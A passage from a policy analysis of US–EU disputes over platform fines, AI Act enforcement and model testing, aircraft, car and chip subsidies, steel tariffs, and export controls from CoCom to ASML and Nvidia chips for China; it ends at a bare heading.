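A law that applies to the largest platforms will apply mostly to American companies, because Europe has hardly any platforms of that size. European regulators have also fined Chinese companies. Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025, and the Commission has since fined the shopping site AliExpress roughly half a billion euros under the DSA, more than four times its fine against X.

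American politicians also inflate the totals. In a July 2026 post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump launches trade investigation into EU after $1 billion fine on Google*, Trump put European fines at $15 billion for Apple, $3 billion for Meta, $2.5 billion for Amazon and more than $18 billion for Google. Most of the Apple figure is €13 billion in back taxes, which the Commission ordered Ireland to collect and Ireland kept. The Commission's five large fines on Google from 2017 to 2026 add up to about €12.1 billion, or $13.6 billion at the rate Reuters used, before the courts reduced them. The Amazon figure matches the $2.5 billion that Amazon agreed to pay the American FTC in September 2025 over Prime subscriptions.

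American authorities have sued the same companies. The Justice Department sued Google over search in 2020, during Trump's first term, and won in August 2024. It won a second case against Google, over advertising technology, in April 2025. When Trump denounced the European advertising fine five months later, his Justice Department was asking the judge to make Google sell part of the same business. The department has also sued Apple. The FTC has sued Amazon and Meta, and lost the Meta case at trial in November 2025.

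This shows that Europe did not invent the complaints against Google, but it doesn't answer ITIF's objection to the DMA. American authorities must prove in court that a company harmed competition, while the DMA does not require such proof. Congress considered a similar law, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which passed a Senate committee in 2022 with votes from both parties but never reached the floor. If it had passed, much of the current dispute would look like a disagreement over details.

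The accusation of bias is about half right. European legislators knew which companies they were regulating and said so, but those companies' conduct would have drawn regulators' attention anyway, and the fines have been small compared with what the law allows.

### Which pattern AI Act enforcement will follow

AI Act cases against frontier developers will look more like the platform cases. Like the DMA, the Act imposes ongoing duties, bases fines on worldwide turnover, uses a size threshold and has no federal equivalent in the United States. The AI Office will continue to supervise developers after fining them.

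The accusation of bias will be somewhat weaker because American companies make up a smaller share of frontier developers than of gatekeepers, and Europe's best-known developer, Mistral, must also comply with the Act. The maximum fine is also lower than under the DMA. But USTR has already named Mistral as a possible target, so the European company with the most to gain from good relations would be among the first hurt by a fight over AI fines.

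In January 2026 the Commission opened a DSA investigation of X over Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI built into it, after users had made it produce sexual images of real people. If the Commission fines X over Grok's output before it brings a case under the AI Act, Washington will probably treat later AI Act cases as a continuation of that dispute, even if they concern biological weapons.

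Testing is closer to a merger review. Before a release, American and European staff may examine the same model at about the same time, and the developer wants consistent answers quickly. The 2002 best practices would transfer easily. The AI Office and the American testing center could align their timetables, ask the developer for a waiver to compare confidential results, and tell each other about planned restrictions before announcing them. Washington could still clear a model that Brussels blocks, as happened with the GE merger, because the two disagree about what counts as harm. They could reduce that risk by agreeing on this in advance, such as by deciding which signs of loss of control justify holding a model back. The competition authorities started that work only after the GE dispute.

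Positive comity might also be more useful for AI than it has been for antitrust. The AI Act mainly covers models that a company has placed on the European market, so the AI Office has little power over a dangerous model that an American developer uses only internally. Brussels would have to ask Washington to act, whereas in antitrust it can open its own case. But Washington would need the legal authority to act on the request, and at present it relies mostly on the developer's consent.

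The Court's 1994 judgment means that the AI Office cannot conclude a binding agreement with an American agency by itself, and even a non-binding one may need the Council's approval. In 2016 (case C-660/13) the Court annulled the Commission's signature of a non-binding memorandum with Switzerland because the Council had not approved it. A purely technical arrangement between testers might not need approval, but asking the Council first would take a few months, much less than the four years it took to repair the 1991 agreement.

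## Subsidies for aircraft, clean energy, steel and computing

Allied governments also quarrel over subsidies. Most large governments back a "champion", a company or industry they want to succeed abroad, and complain when an ally's champion takes sales from their own. A common rule on subsidies is therefore a good test of whether allies will accept limits on companies they care about. Washington and Brussels have tried to keep such a rule for aircraft since 1992, with long interruptions.

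### The 1992 agreement on aircraft

Airbus began in 1970 as a joint project of European aerospace companies, and their governments lent it much of the money to develop each new airliner. Airbus repaid this "launch aid" through a fee on every plane it sold, so taxpayers lost money if a model sold badly. Boeing received no such loans, but it did research for the Pentagon and NASA and could use some of the results in its civil aircraft.

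In 1989 the United States filed a trade complaint over a German guarantee that protected Airbus's German partner against exchange-rate losses. American officials told GAO, Congress's audit office, that they later suspended a broader case against Airbus subsidies in return for new talks. Those talks produced an agreement in July 1992.

The agreement banned support for production and limited support for development. Under the text that the US government's Trade Compliance Center publishes, a government could back a new airliner only if a cautious appraisal showed that the government would probably recover its money within 17 years. It could lend up to 33 percent of the development cost, the first 25 percentage points at its own borrowing rate and the other 8 at a rate one point higher.

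If a plane cost $10 billion to develop, governments could lend Airbus $3.3 billion, including $2.5 billion at their own borrowing rate. A bank would charge more because new planes sometimes fail. If a bank charged four percentage points more, borrowing the $2.5 billion from governments would alone save Airbus $100 million a year in interest until it started repaying.

The agreement capped indirect support, such as the benefits of government research, at 3 percent of the civil aircraft industry's turnover. Airbus describes this as permission for Boeing to receive grants. Indirect support is harder to measure than a loan, which has a contract and an interest rate that anyone can check, because people can dispute how much a NASA wind-tunnel programme helped Boeing design an airliner. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, blamed the agreement's failure on the vague definition of indirect support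 and the lack of any way to enforce the limits. The EU asked for changes in 1997, while it was reviewing Boeing's merger with McDonnell Douglas, and the United States refused.

The agreement became a problem for Washington when, in 2003, Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time. Harry Stonecipher, Boeing's chief executive, argued that the 1992 limits had been meant to help a start-up, and US trade officials pressed Europe to end launch aid, as FlightGlobal reported. Boeing particularly feared European loans for a competitor to its planned 7E7, later named the 787.

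On 6 October 2004, four weeks before a presidential election, the United States withdrew from the agreement and filed a case against the EU at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The EU filed its own case the same day. The 33 percent cap had lasted twelve years, during most of which Boeing was well ahead of Airbus.

### Two WTO cases and a truce

WTO rules allow most subsidies unless they harm another member's industry. The US and the EU therefore each had to show that the other's support had caused its own planemaker to lose sales. If a losing government doesn't remove the harm, an arbitrator decides how much of its trade the winner may put tariffs on, and the winner, not the WTO, collects the money.

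WTO judges ruled against both sides, finding that launch aid to Airbus had caused Boeing to lose sales, and that NASA research money and state tax breaks for Boeing had caused Airbus to lose sales. The cases did little to stop new support. European governments lent Airbus money for the A350 while the litigation continued, and in 2013 Washington state extended Boeing's tax breaks to win the assembly of the 777X.

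In October 2019 an arbitrator allowed the United States to retaliate against about $7.5 billion a year of European trade, according to Scoop's *Arbitrator issues decision in Airbus subsidy dispute*. The first tariff came 15 years after the first complaint. A year after the decision, the EU received permission to retaliate against about $4 billion of American trade.

The tariffs covered aircraft but also cheese, wine, whisky and tobacco, whose producers had nothing to do with the dispute. Rappler (2021) reported that businesses had paid more than $3.3 billion in duties by June 2021. The pressure had some effect. In 2020 Washington state repealed the tax break that the WTO had condemned, and Airbus agreed to pay higher interest on its French and Spanish loans for the A350.

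The two sides suspended the tariffs for four months in March 2021, and on 15 June they extended the truce to five years. Britain, by then outside the EU, made a parallel deal two days later. USTR (2021) announced that both sides intended financing for large aircraft to be on market terms. They did not restore a numerical cap or withdraw their WTO cases, and Airbus did not have to repay past subsidies. Air Freight News reported at the time that some trade experts thought President Biden had given up leverage for too little in return.

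### Did Chinese aircraft bring the truce?

Biden presented the Airbus-Boeing truce partly as a step against China. In *Statement by President Joseph R. Biden, Jr* (2021), he promised joint work to counter Chinese practices in the aircraft industry, including cooperation on investment and technology transfer. McGregor, a consultant, told Connecticut Public (2021) that the dispute was "minor compared to the threat and challenges China presents". The Chinese government had founded a planemaker, Comac, to compete with both companies.

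The timing fits other explanations better. Comac dates from 2008, and its C919 airliner first flew in 2017, but the United States still imposed its tariffs on Europe in 2019. Comac did not deliver a C919 to an airline until December 2022, eighteen months after the truce. By early 2021, Europe had begun to retaliate, the pandemic had badly hurt both planemakers, and the new American president wanted better relations with allies. DW, the German broadcaster, listed that last motive alongside Comac.

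If China had been the main reason for the truce, the allies would probably also have acted together against it. In 2021 they said they aimed for a wider agreement on aircraft subsidies and on investments by "non-market actors", but Air Freight News noted in June 2026 that they had reached none. Meanwhile, Airbus opened a second assembly line in Tianjin in 2025, and Boeing continued to seek Chinese orders. There isn't much evidence that worry about China caused the truce, though it probably made the truce easier to defend at home.

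### The Airbus loan and the truce since July 2026

The EU formally extended the truce with a regulation, published on 7 July 2026, that keeps its tariffs suspended indefinitely, subject to review. According to *EU-US Boeing Airbus dispute*, a circular from the grain traders' association Gafta, the Commission's reason was that the United States had not reimposed its duties. Washington had not officially extended its suspension by late July, although people familiar with the matter told Reuters that both governments had in effect dropped the case.

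President Trump also held back from new tariffs on aircraft. In a proclamation of 9 July (Federal Register, 2026), he agreed with his commerce secretary that imports of aircraft, engines and parts threaten national security, but he ordered negotiations, with a progress report due within 180 days (by early January 2027).

A loan from the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's lending arm, then reopened the dispute. On 29 June the bank had committed €3 billion to Airbus for research and development and signed a first loan of €1 billion. Boeing asked USTR to demand the full terms, according to Air Freight News' *Boeing asks US to intervene over record EU loan to Airbus*, and noted that the EU had decided to extend the truce only four days earlier. Airbus has talked of a new airliner as early as 2030, the year the loan package ends.

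A spokesperson for the European Investment Bank (EIB) called the loan "a normal loan, carrying interest", but the bank's *EIB commits €3 billion to Airbus to boost Europe’s industrial base* (2026) calls the €3 billion total "unprecedented" and Airbus "the European aerospace champion". These descriptions are hard to reconcile, which could matter legally. In the first WTO case, judges found that earlier EIB loans to Airbus fell outside the subsidy rules because the bank lent to companies in many industries. That argument may be harder to make for a record sum lent to a company the bank itself calls a champion.

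On 26 October Greer said he still had no details and warned that the loan could violate the 2021 deal. The EU rejected this and said it remained "fully committed" to the deal, according to Naharnet's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (2026). The dispute could do damage well beyond aircraft. Rogelberg (2026), in *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce*, writes that if the wider trade deal collapses, the United States could impose a 30 percent tariff and Europe could retaliate against more than $100 billion of goods. In July, Greer had already cited the Airbus loan in his statement on the Google fine as further evidence that Europe targets leading American companies.

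The truce has held so far, but it hasn't been tested by launch aid for a new airliner, the problem that ended the 1992 agreement. Neither company launched an all-new airliner between 2021 and 2026, so no European government had to choose between the truce and launch aid. Governments will face that choice when Airbus launches its next plane.

### American tax credits and European state aid

Congress wrote the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 with little thought for Europe. The law offered buyers of electric cars a tax credit of up to $7,500, but only for cars with final assembly in North America. Later conditions tied the credit to the origin of the battery's minerals and components. Imported models from European, Japanese and Korean carmakers lost the credit the day Biden signed the law.

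The Senate passed the bill 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie, so Democrats could not lose the vote of Joe Manchin of West Virginia, who had insisted on the sourcing rules. In Putnam's terms, the domestic deal was finished before the international talks began, and reopening it would have risked the whole law. Canada had avoided the problem by lobbying early. An earlier draft favored assembly in the United States, but the final text favors assembly in North America.

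Washington and Brussels set up a task force in October 2022. Biden admitted in December that the law had "glitches", but he could not ask Congress to amend it, so his officials looked for flexibility in the existing text. A separate credit for commercial vehicles had no assembly rule, and on 29 December the Treasury confirmed that a leasing company could claim it for a car leased to an ordinary driver.

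For example, a finance company could buy an imported German car, claim $7,500 and pass it on to the driver, lowering payments on a three-year lease by about $208 a month. The Commission welcomed the guidance, but Manchin protested that it defeated the purpose of his rules. Leasing grew quickly, and by 2024 Americans leased well over a third of their new electric cars.

Europe also responded with its own subsidies. In March 2023 the Commission loosened its rules on state aid, which normally stop EU governments from subsidizing companies in ways that distort competition. The new rules let a government match the subsidy a company could get outside Europe. Germany was the first to use them, for a €902 million package that the Commission approved in January 2024 to keep the Swedish battery maker Northvolt from building a factory in the United States instead. Northvolt went bankrupt in 2025 before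 the German factory had made a battery.

Looser state aid rules also caused disputes inside the EU, because rich governments can afford to give more aid. Germany and France accounted for more than three quarters of the aid that the Commission had approved under its crisis rules by early 2023, and smaller countries complained that the change would help German and French companies at their expense.

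Congress ended the dispute in July 2025 for reasons unrelated to Europe. A Republican budget law abolished both car credits for vehicles bought after 30 September. The EU had never brought a WTO case against the credits, though China had.

### The steel arrangement that missed its deadline

A shared rival has not been enough to unite the allies on steel. China makes more than half of the world's steel, and American and European officials both blame its surplus for low prices and closed mills.

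The dispute dates from 2018, when Trump, citing national security, put tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminum, including European metal, and the EU retaliated. In October 2021 the Biden administration agreed to let in a fixed amount of European metal each year without the tariff, including 3.3 million tonnes of steel. The EU suspended its retaliation, and the two sides gave themselves until 31 October 2023 to negotiate a Global Arrangement on Sustainable Steel and Aluminum. It would have kept out metal from countries with excess capacity and favored metal made with low carbon emissions.

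They missed the deadline because each side's plan required the other to change its own policy. Washington proposed a club whose members would charge common tariffs on outsiders, with higher rates for dirtier metal. Brussels thought a tariff aimed at China without a prior investigation would break WTO rules. It preferred its own carbon border levy, which charges importers for the emissions from making a product and would also apply to American steel. The EU also wanted Washington to abolish the 2018 tariffs for good, which Biden was unwilling to do a year before an election in which Pennsylvania would be crucial.

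The United States and the EU extended the temporary quotas instead, and Trump scrapped them in March 2025. He raised the tariff on steel and aluminum to 50 percent that June. Greer said Europe had rejected efforts by successive administrations to cooperate on excess capacity. In October 2025 the Commission proposed to cut the EU's tariff-free steel imports by almost half and charge a 50 percent tariff on anything above that. Both sides thus moved toward high barriers against Chinese steel, but also against each other's.

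This counts against the "rivals first" position. The allies agreed about the threat, but the talks still failed over the help each would have had to stop giving its own steelmakers.

### Chip subsidies

The United States and the EU each passed a chips act to expand domestic semiconductor manufacturing. The American law of August 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing grants and a 25 percent investment tax credit. The European one, in force since September 2023, aimed to mobilize €43 billion in public and private money and raise Europe's share of world production to 20 percent by 2030. According to the law firm Steptoe, Europe is on course to reach 11.7 percent.

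These laws caused much less trouble than the car credits. In December 2022 the two sides agreed to tell each other about their chip subsidies and to warn each other of shortages, and in 2024 they extended the arrangement for three years. It obliges neither of them to spend less. Chipmaking also has fewer direct transatlantic rivals than aircraft. A new factory in Arizona buys Dutch machines, a new factory in Dresden belongs mostly to the Taiwanese company TSMC, and both governments have courted the same foreign investors. (Allies quarrel much more over the export controls on chips.)

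Even so, the competition for factories had losers. Germany promised the American company Intel almost €10 billion for a plant in Magdeburg, but Intel cancelled the plant in July 2025. A month later the US government converted grants to Intel into a stake of about 10 percent, so it now owns part of a company whose competitors and customers it regulates.

### European computing and the preference for European suppliers

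Europe's newest subsidies are for the data centers that train and run AI models. In early 2025 the EU announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", sites with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Von der Leyen told EU leaders on 13 November 2026 that Europe plans seven of them for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*. Microsoft alone committed $80 billion to AI data centers in one year (Kumar and Chhangani, 2025, *The summer of AI Action Plans*).

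American companies have little reason to object to the gigafactories, because most of the money for chips will probably go to Nvidia or its American competitors. As part of the 2025 trade deal, the EU said it intended to buy $40 billion of American AI chips.

The Commission's sovereignty package of June 2026 is different because it would keep American cloud and AI companies out of the most sensitive public contracts. Dawn reported that the Commission was reacting both to supply crises with China over chips and rare earths and to fear of the United States. That fear has some basis. Steptoe reports that the International Criminal Court in The Hague had to give up American digital services after Washington sanctioned it.

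In May, before the Commission published its proposals, Steptoe expected them to include a law to triple Europe's "sovereign" cloud capacity within seven years and new powers for the Commission to invest directly in chip factories. Three American companies hold more than 70 percent of the European cloud market, so even a narrow preference for European suppliers would reduce their sales. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposals and can narrow them.

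In 2022, European officials complained that an American law reserved public money for local producers, and American officials now say the same about a European plan. Steptoe describes a possible solution that resembles the leased-car fix. If the two sides signed security agreements for particular sectors, American companies could qualify for some contracts under "Made in Europe" rules. The two sides reached a critical minerals agreement in April 2026, which shows that they can still make deals of this kind.

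American policy also has the problem of favoring national champions. Kumar and Chhangani point out that under the 2025 AI Action Plan, the United States aims to sell allies the "full stack" of American AI, from chips to models. Washington regards allies mainly as customers, but Brussels increasingly wants to be a supplier.

### Tariffs on allies for excess capacity

On 25 November 2026 USTR proposed tariffs on 14 economies for "structural excess capacity", meaning factory output that subsidies keep high. The list includes China but also the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Switzerland. *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Chinese goods would face the highest rate, 20 percent. The tariffs need a public hearing first and may not start until January.

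The stated purpose of the tariffs in the excess-capacity case is to counter subsidies, but they also help replace earlier tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down in February. Trump had imposed those on most countries under an emergency law. After the ruling he introduced a temporary 10 percent tariff, and the EU paused its ratification of the trade deal because the new tariff came on top of normal duties, as Holland & Knight (2026) explained. In July the administration imposed Section 301 tariffs over forced labor, which JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency, described as a way to restore the earlier policy.

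American and European officials first used the term "excess capacity" mainly about Chinese steel, a problem they were supposed to address together. Washington is now using the same complaint against the governments it wanted as partners. The European Parliament approved the trade deal on condition that the EU can suspend it if the United States doesn't carry out its commitments by the end of 2026. Tariffs that push the total on European goods above the agreed 15 percent would give the Parliament a strong reason to demand suspension.

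### Who would have paid for a compromise

Industrial policy broke or prevented agreements when a compromise would have reduced sales for a government's own national champion. When taxpayers could pay instead, or nobody had to pay, governments changed the terms and carried on.

| Case | Who would have paid for a compromise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 aircraft agreement, by 2004 | Boeing, which had fallen behind Airbus | The United States withdrew |
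| 2021 aircraft truce | Nobody, since both planemakers kept most of their support | No tariffs since, but a dispute over the EIB loan |
| Electric car credits, 2022 | Mostly American taxpayers | A fix for leased cars within five months |
| Steel and aluminum arrangement | Steelmakers on both sides | No agreement, then higher tariffs |
| Information on chip subsidies | Nobody | Extended in 2024 |

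The main exceptions are the tax break Boeing lost and the higher interest Airbus accepted in 2020. Those concessions came after fifteen years of litigation and billions of dollars in tariffs, and were small compared with the support each company had received.

The EU has already had a similar dispute over frontier AI. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act and proposed codes of conduct instead. France wanted to protect Mistral, and Germany had hopes for the start-up Aleph Alpha. The final law kept binding duties but reserved the strictest for the largest models, so the effort to protect national champions changed the law's terms without stopping it. Aleph Alpha has since stopped trying to compete with the largest developers.

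An agreement on testing would be easier to keep if governments paid for the tests. They can hire the testers and buy the computing time, as Britain already does for its own institute. But a developer loses the most when a test delays a release and a competitor releases first, and neither Congress nor a European parliament is likely to compensate a company for months of lost sales.

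## Export controls against a rival state

The steel talks failed even though both sides blamed China, and a steel tariff at least brings in revenue and pleases the industry at home. An export control does neither, and it takes sales from the government's own companies. Foreign competitors can pick up those sales if their governments don't act too. In a hypothetical case, Washington stops a Chinese chipmaker from buying $10 million of American etching machines, and the chipmaker buys $7 million of similar machines from Japan. The American supplier loses $10 million in sales, but the chipmaker is only $3 million short. A government that controls exports alone therefore soon asks its allies to join, and the allies' exporters resist.

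Supporters of "rivals first" expect fear of China to outweigh these losses. The United States and its allies first tried to maintain common export controls against the Soviet Union, an effort that lasted 44 years.

### CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in January 1950. In its last years its 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. It rested on an informal understanding rather than a treaty, so no parliament had to ratify it, and for years members barely admitted that it existed.

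The members kept lists of arms, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses, such as machine tools and later computers. They argued mostly about the industrial list. Every member had to consent to adding an item and to granting a general exception, the permission a government needed before one of its companies could sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc. For less sensitive goods on the list, a government could decide alone and notify the others.

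CoCom's unanimity rule kept its list of controlled exports shorter than Washington wanted, but every government had agreed to each item and so had some reason to enforce it. The rule also let any member block an ally's sale by objecting to an exception. During the détente of the 1970s, the United States asked for more exceptions than any other member, and members approved most requests. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington announced that it would no longer agree to general exceptions for the Soviet Union, and the unanimity rule let it block them alone.

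CoCom could not punish anyone. Each government licensed and prosecuted its own exporters under its own law, and CoCom's small Paris staff had no inspectors. The United States had other ways to apply pressure. The Battle Act of 1951 directed the president to cut off aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc, but presidents granted waivers instead.

In 1952, during the Korean War, the allies adopted a longer list of controlled exports for China than for the Soviet Union. British exporters saw little sense in this, since China could buy the same goods through the Soviet Union. In May 1957 Britain dropped the extra controls without American consent, and most other allies soon followed. The United States kept its own embargo on China until 1971.

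CoCom held for most of the Cold War for a narrow set of goods. Its main list survived because members shortened it when it became too costly, with large cuts in 1954 and 1958. They closed the committee in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

### The Siberian pipeline

In 1981 West European companies and banks agreed to help build a pipeline of about 4,500 kilometres to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. They would supply pipe and compressors on credit, and their countries would buy the gas. American officials thought the pipeline would earn Moscow hard currency and make Europe dependent on Soviet energy, but the allies would not put the equipment on CoCom's export control list.

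Poland's communist government declared martial law that December, and President Reagan responded by barring American companies from exporting oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The ban stopped General Electric from supplying turbine parts, but a French company could make the same parts under a General Electric licence. On 18 June 1982, less than two weeks after a summit with the allies at Versailles, Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American technology under licence, even where they had already signed contracts.

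The European Community protested that the American order broke international law. Britain used a 1980 statute to forbid companies, including the turbine maker John Brown, to obey it. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, a Texas company, to deliver its compressors. In September a court in The Hague told the Dutch subsidiary of another American company to deliver seismic equipment it had sold for use in the Soviet Union. Washington cut off several of the companies from American goods and technology, but they shipped anyway.

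Europeans also noticed that the ban stopped British and French factories from selling to Moscow but spared American farmers. Reagan had lifted President Carter's embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981, and in July 1982 he offered to extend the grain agreement for another year. Margaret Thatcher, who agreed with Reagan about the Soviet Union more than any other European leader did, said publicly that the ban was wrong.

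Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982, less than five months after extending them. He presented this as part of an allied agreement to study trade with the Soviet bloc, but France immediately denied having made such an agreement. Soviet gas reached France through the new route at the start of 1984.

The allies broke no promise in this dispute because they had made none. Reagan had bypassed CoCom, the committee where they could have refused, and they refused by other means. CoCom was undamaged, and its members held high-level meetings more often afterward.

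### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union computer-guided machines for milling ship propellers. Kongsberg, an arms company owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the controllers. The export papers falsely described the machines as simpler models that the rules allowed. The machines could cut propellers precisely enough to make submarines quieter, but Soviet submarines had started to become quieter before they arrived, so the damage is hard to measure.

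A former employee of a trading company involved in the sale wrote to CoCom in late 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine, accepted its denial and dropped the matter until Washington pressed them in 1987. Members of Congress then smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports from Toshiba and Kongsberg. American companies that relied on Toshiba parts lobbied against the ban. The final law, passed in 1988, banned imports only from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years, and kept the parent companies out of most US government contracts.

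Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five and hired more licensing staff, and Norway closed the trading arm. In January 1988 the CoCom members agreed to control fewer goods and to enforce the controls better.

This case turned out better for the alliance than the 1982 pipeline dispute, although the offense was much worse. The Japanese and Norwegian governments agreed that the machines should never have gone to the Soviet Union, so American anger pushed them toward controls they already accepted in principle. In 1982 the European governments thought the sales were legitimate, and American penalties only made them more determined to go ahead.

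### Why controls on China are harder

The political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno compare CoCom with today's controls in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025). They argue that the allies struggled to balance security against trade even when the target was the Soviet Union, and that doing so is harder with China because its economy is so closely tied to theirs.

The Soviet Union bought less than 3 percent of West Germany's exports in the early 1980s, and sold it mostly oil, gas and other raw materials. China buys close to a third of the world's chips. It also refines almost 90 percent of the world's rare earths, which go into magnets for cars, weapons and machinery, according to *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank. An ally that offends China can therefore lose supplies as well as customers.

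China used this power in the autumn of 2025, after Washington extended its controls to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms on its export control list. Beijing restricted rare earth exports to all buyers, including European companies unconnected to the American rule. Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October, and each suspended his measure for a year (Calcara and Meyers, 2026, *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*). Europe took no part in the talks, though its factories depended on the result.

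On 30 September 2025, partly under American pressure, the Dutch government issued an order giving it power over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. China stopped exports of the chips that Nexperia packages in Chinese plants, carmakers across Europe ran short, and the Dutch suspended the order within two months.

China also has a better chance of making what it cannot buy than the Soviet Union had. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre chip that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had produced without ASML's most advanced machines. Calcara and Meyers note that nobody can know how far China would have advanced without the controls, or whether the controls made it try harder.

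The allies no longer have a committee like CoCom. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, gives no member a veto over another's sales, and its members include Russia. The arrangement has been unable to act since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Washington therefore negotiates directly with the few governments whose companies make what China needs, and each of them faces Beijing's reaction largely alone.

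### Machines for making chips

Lithography machines use light to project circuit patterns onto silicon. ASML's older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines cannot print patterns as fine as its extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) ones, but a factory can still use them to make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times, as SMIC did for the Huawei chip. This method is slower and wastes more silicon.

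The first Trump administration asked the Dutch government to keep EUV machines out of China, and in 2019 the Dutch let ASML's export licence lapse. No Chinese customer has received an EUV machine. The restriction was easy to accept because ASML had other buyers for every EUV machine it could build.

The United States and its allies found it harder to agree on DUV machines. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and American chipmaking equipment to China without waiting for them. American equipment makers then complained that Japanese and Dutch competitors could take their orders. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced DUV machines in September, though neither country's rules named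 China.

Chinese chipmakers responded by buying the older machines they could still get, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to about 41 percent in 2024. American officials also wanted ASML to stop servicing machines already in China, and Germany to control exports of the parts that Zeiss and Trumpf make for ASML. They considered using the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which the United States claims power over foreign-made goods that rely on American technology, much as Reagan did in 1982.

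The threat worked better this time. In September 2024 the Dutch brought two older DUV models under their own licensing, and when Washington applied the rule to chipmaking equipment that December, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they had their own controls. ASML gets its EUV light sources from a subsidiary in San Diego and could hardly operate without American parts, so the Dutch government could not tell it to ignore American law, as Britain had told John Brown. The exemption also let the Dutch keep deciding on licences themselves in return for their cooperation.

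American and European officials each suspected the other side of putting sales first. Some European officials thought the controls were really industrial policy, because Washington regularly gave American toolmakers licences to sell to China while the Dutch applied strict controls to ASML. American officials could point to ASML's rising share of sales in China. Japan worried about retaliation. Toyota told officials in Tokyo in 2024 that Beijing might cut off critical minerals if Japan tightened its controls further.

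Congress now wants to replace persuasion with law. According to Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, the MATCH Act would in effect stop ASML from selling new machines to China and servicing those already there, under threat of American sanctions. The bill looked unlikely to pass until the Megaspeed scandal weakened Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had argued for selling to China. In mid-November Reiners expected Congress to add it to the annual defense bill. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue, or roughly €7 billion a year at recent sales. No American company makes competing lithography machines, so American companies would lose nothing directly in this field.

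The Netherlands took its complaint to the EU's trade ministers on 30 November 2026, with support from Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Several ministers raised the bill with Greer, who joined by video. Šefčovič said afterward that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026) reported that he also said the EU shared the American aim.

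Šefčovič insisted that there was "no leakage" from Europe's controls, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). Even if he is right, that does not answer Washington's main complaint, which is about what Europe allows ASML to sell and repair legally, not smuggling. Reiners explains the disagreement better. European governments want to protect themselves from Chinese overcapacity and from dependence on Chinese suppliers, but they do not share Washington's interest in holding back Chinese AI. Their companies benefit when Chinese developers compete with American ones.

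The MATCH Act would leave the president some discretion over enforcement, and Trump has tried to keep good relations with Xi. Reiners thinks Trump might decline to use the act's toughest provisions, but ASML would then depend on how each administration chose to enforce the law. Reiners suggests a bargain in which Europe takes concrete steps to reduce its reliance on China and Washington stops trying to dictate Europe's export controls.

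### Chips for allies and chips for China

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which sorted the world into three groups for access to advanced AI chips. Eighteen partners, including Britain, Japan, Canada and ten EU states, would face few limits. China, Russia and other rivals would get almost nothing. Most other countries, including 17 EU members, would need licences for large orders and face a national ceiling, which officials put at about 50,000 advanced chips over two years. (The rule also restricted exports of the trained parameters of the most powerful closed models.)

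The lower tier included Poland, the Baltic states, Greece and Portugal, all NATO members. Washington reasoned that chips might reach China or Russia through countries with weak enforcement. But the EU is a single market, so a German company could buy chips freely and then be unable to move them to its own data center in Poland. Calcara and Meyers say the rule was probably the lowest point in transatlantic relations over AI.

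The Trump administration withdrew the diffusion rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Its Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies. European complaints may have helped, but the allies got their way because Nvidia, an American company, had also lobbied hard against the rule.

Policy toward China changed direction several times that year. In April the administration banned sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. In July it reversed the ban, reportedly in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200 for a 25 percent fee. The H200 has about six times the processing performance of the H20 by the measure that American controls use.

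One serious argument for selling Nvidia chips to China is the "moving gap" described by the Elcano Royal Institute, in which Nvidia sells China its previous generation of chips and uses the revenue to develop the next. China stays six to 18 months behind, instead of the four to five years the Biden administration originally wanted. The sales may also reduce China's incentive to develop its own chips. Beijing seems to have understood this, since in 2025 it told large technology companies to stop buying some Nvidia chips.

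But a Dutch minister can make the same argument for repairing old DUV machines. Calcara and Meyers find that Washington uses export controls for security, for industrial advantage and as bargaining chips in trade talks, and that Europeans cannot tell which purpose will prevail. An ally that gives up sales for security looks foolish if Washington then allows the sale of something more powerful for a fee. The same problem arose with grain in 1982, except that the US government now takes a share of the money.

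### Pax Silica

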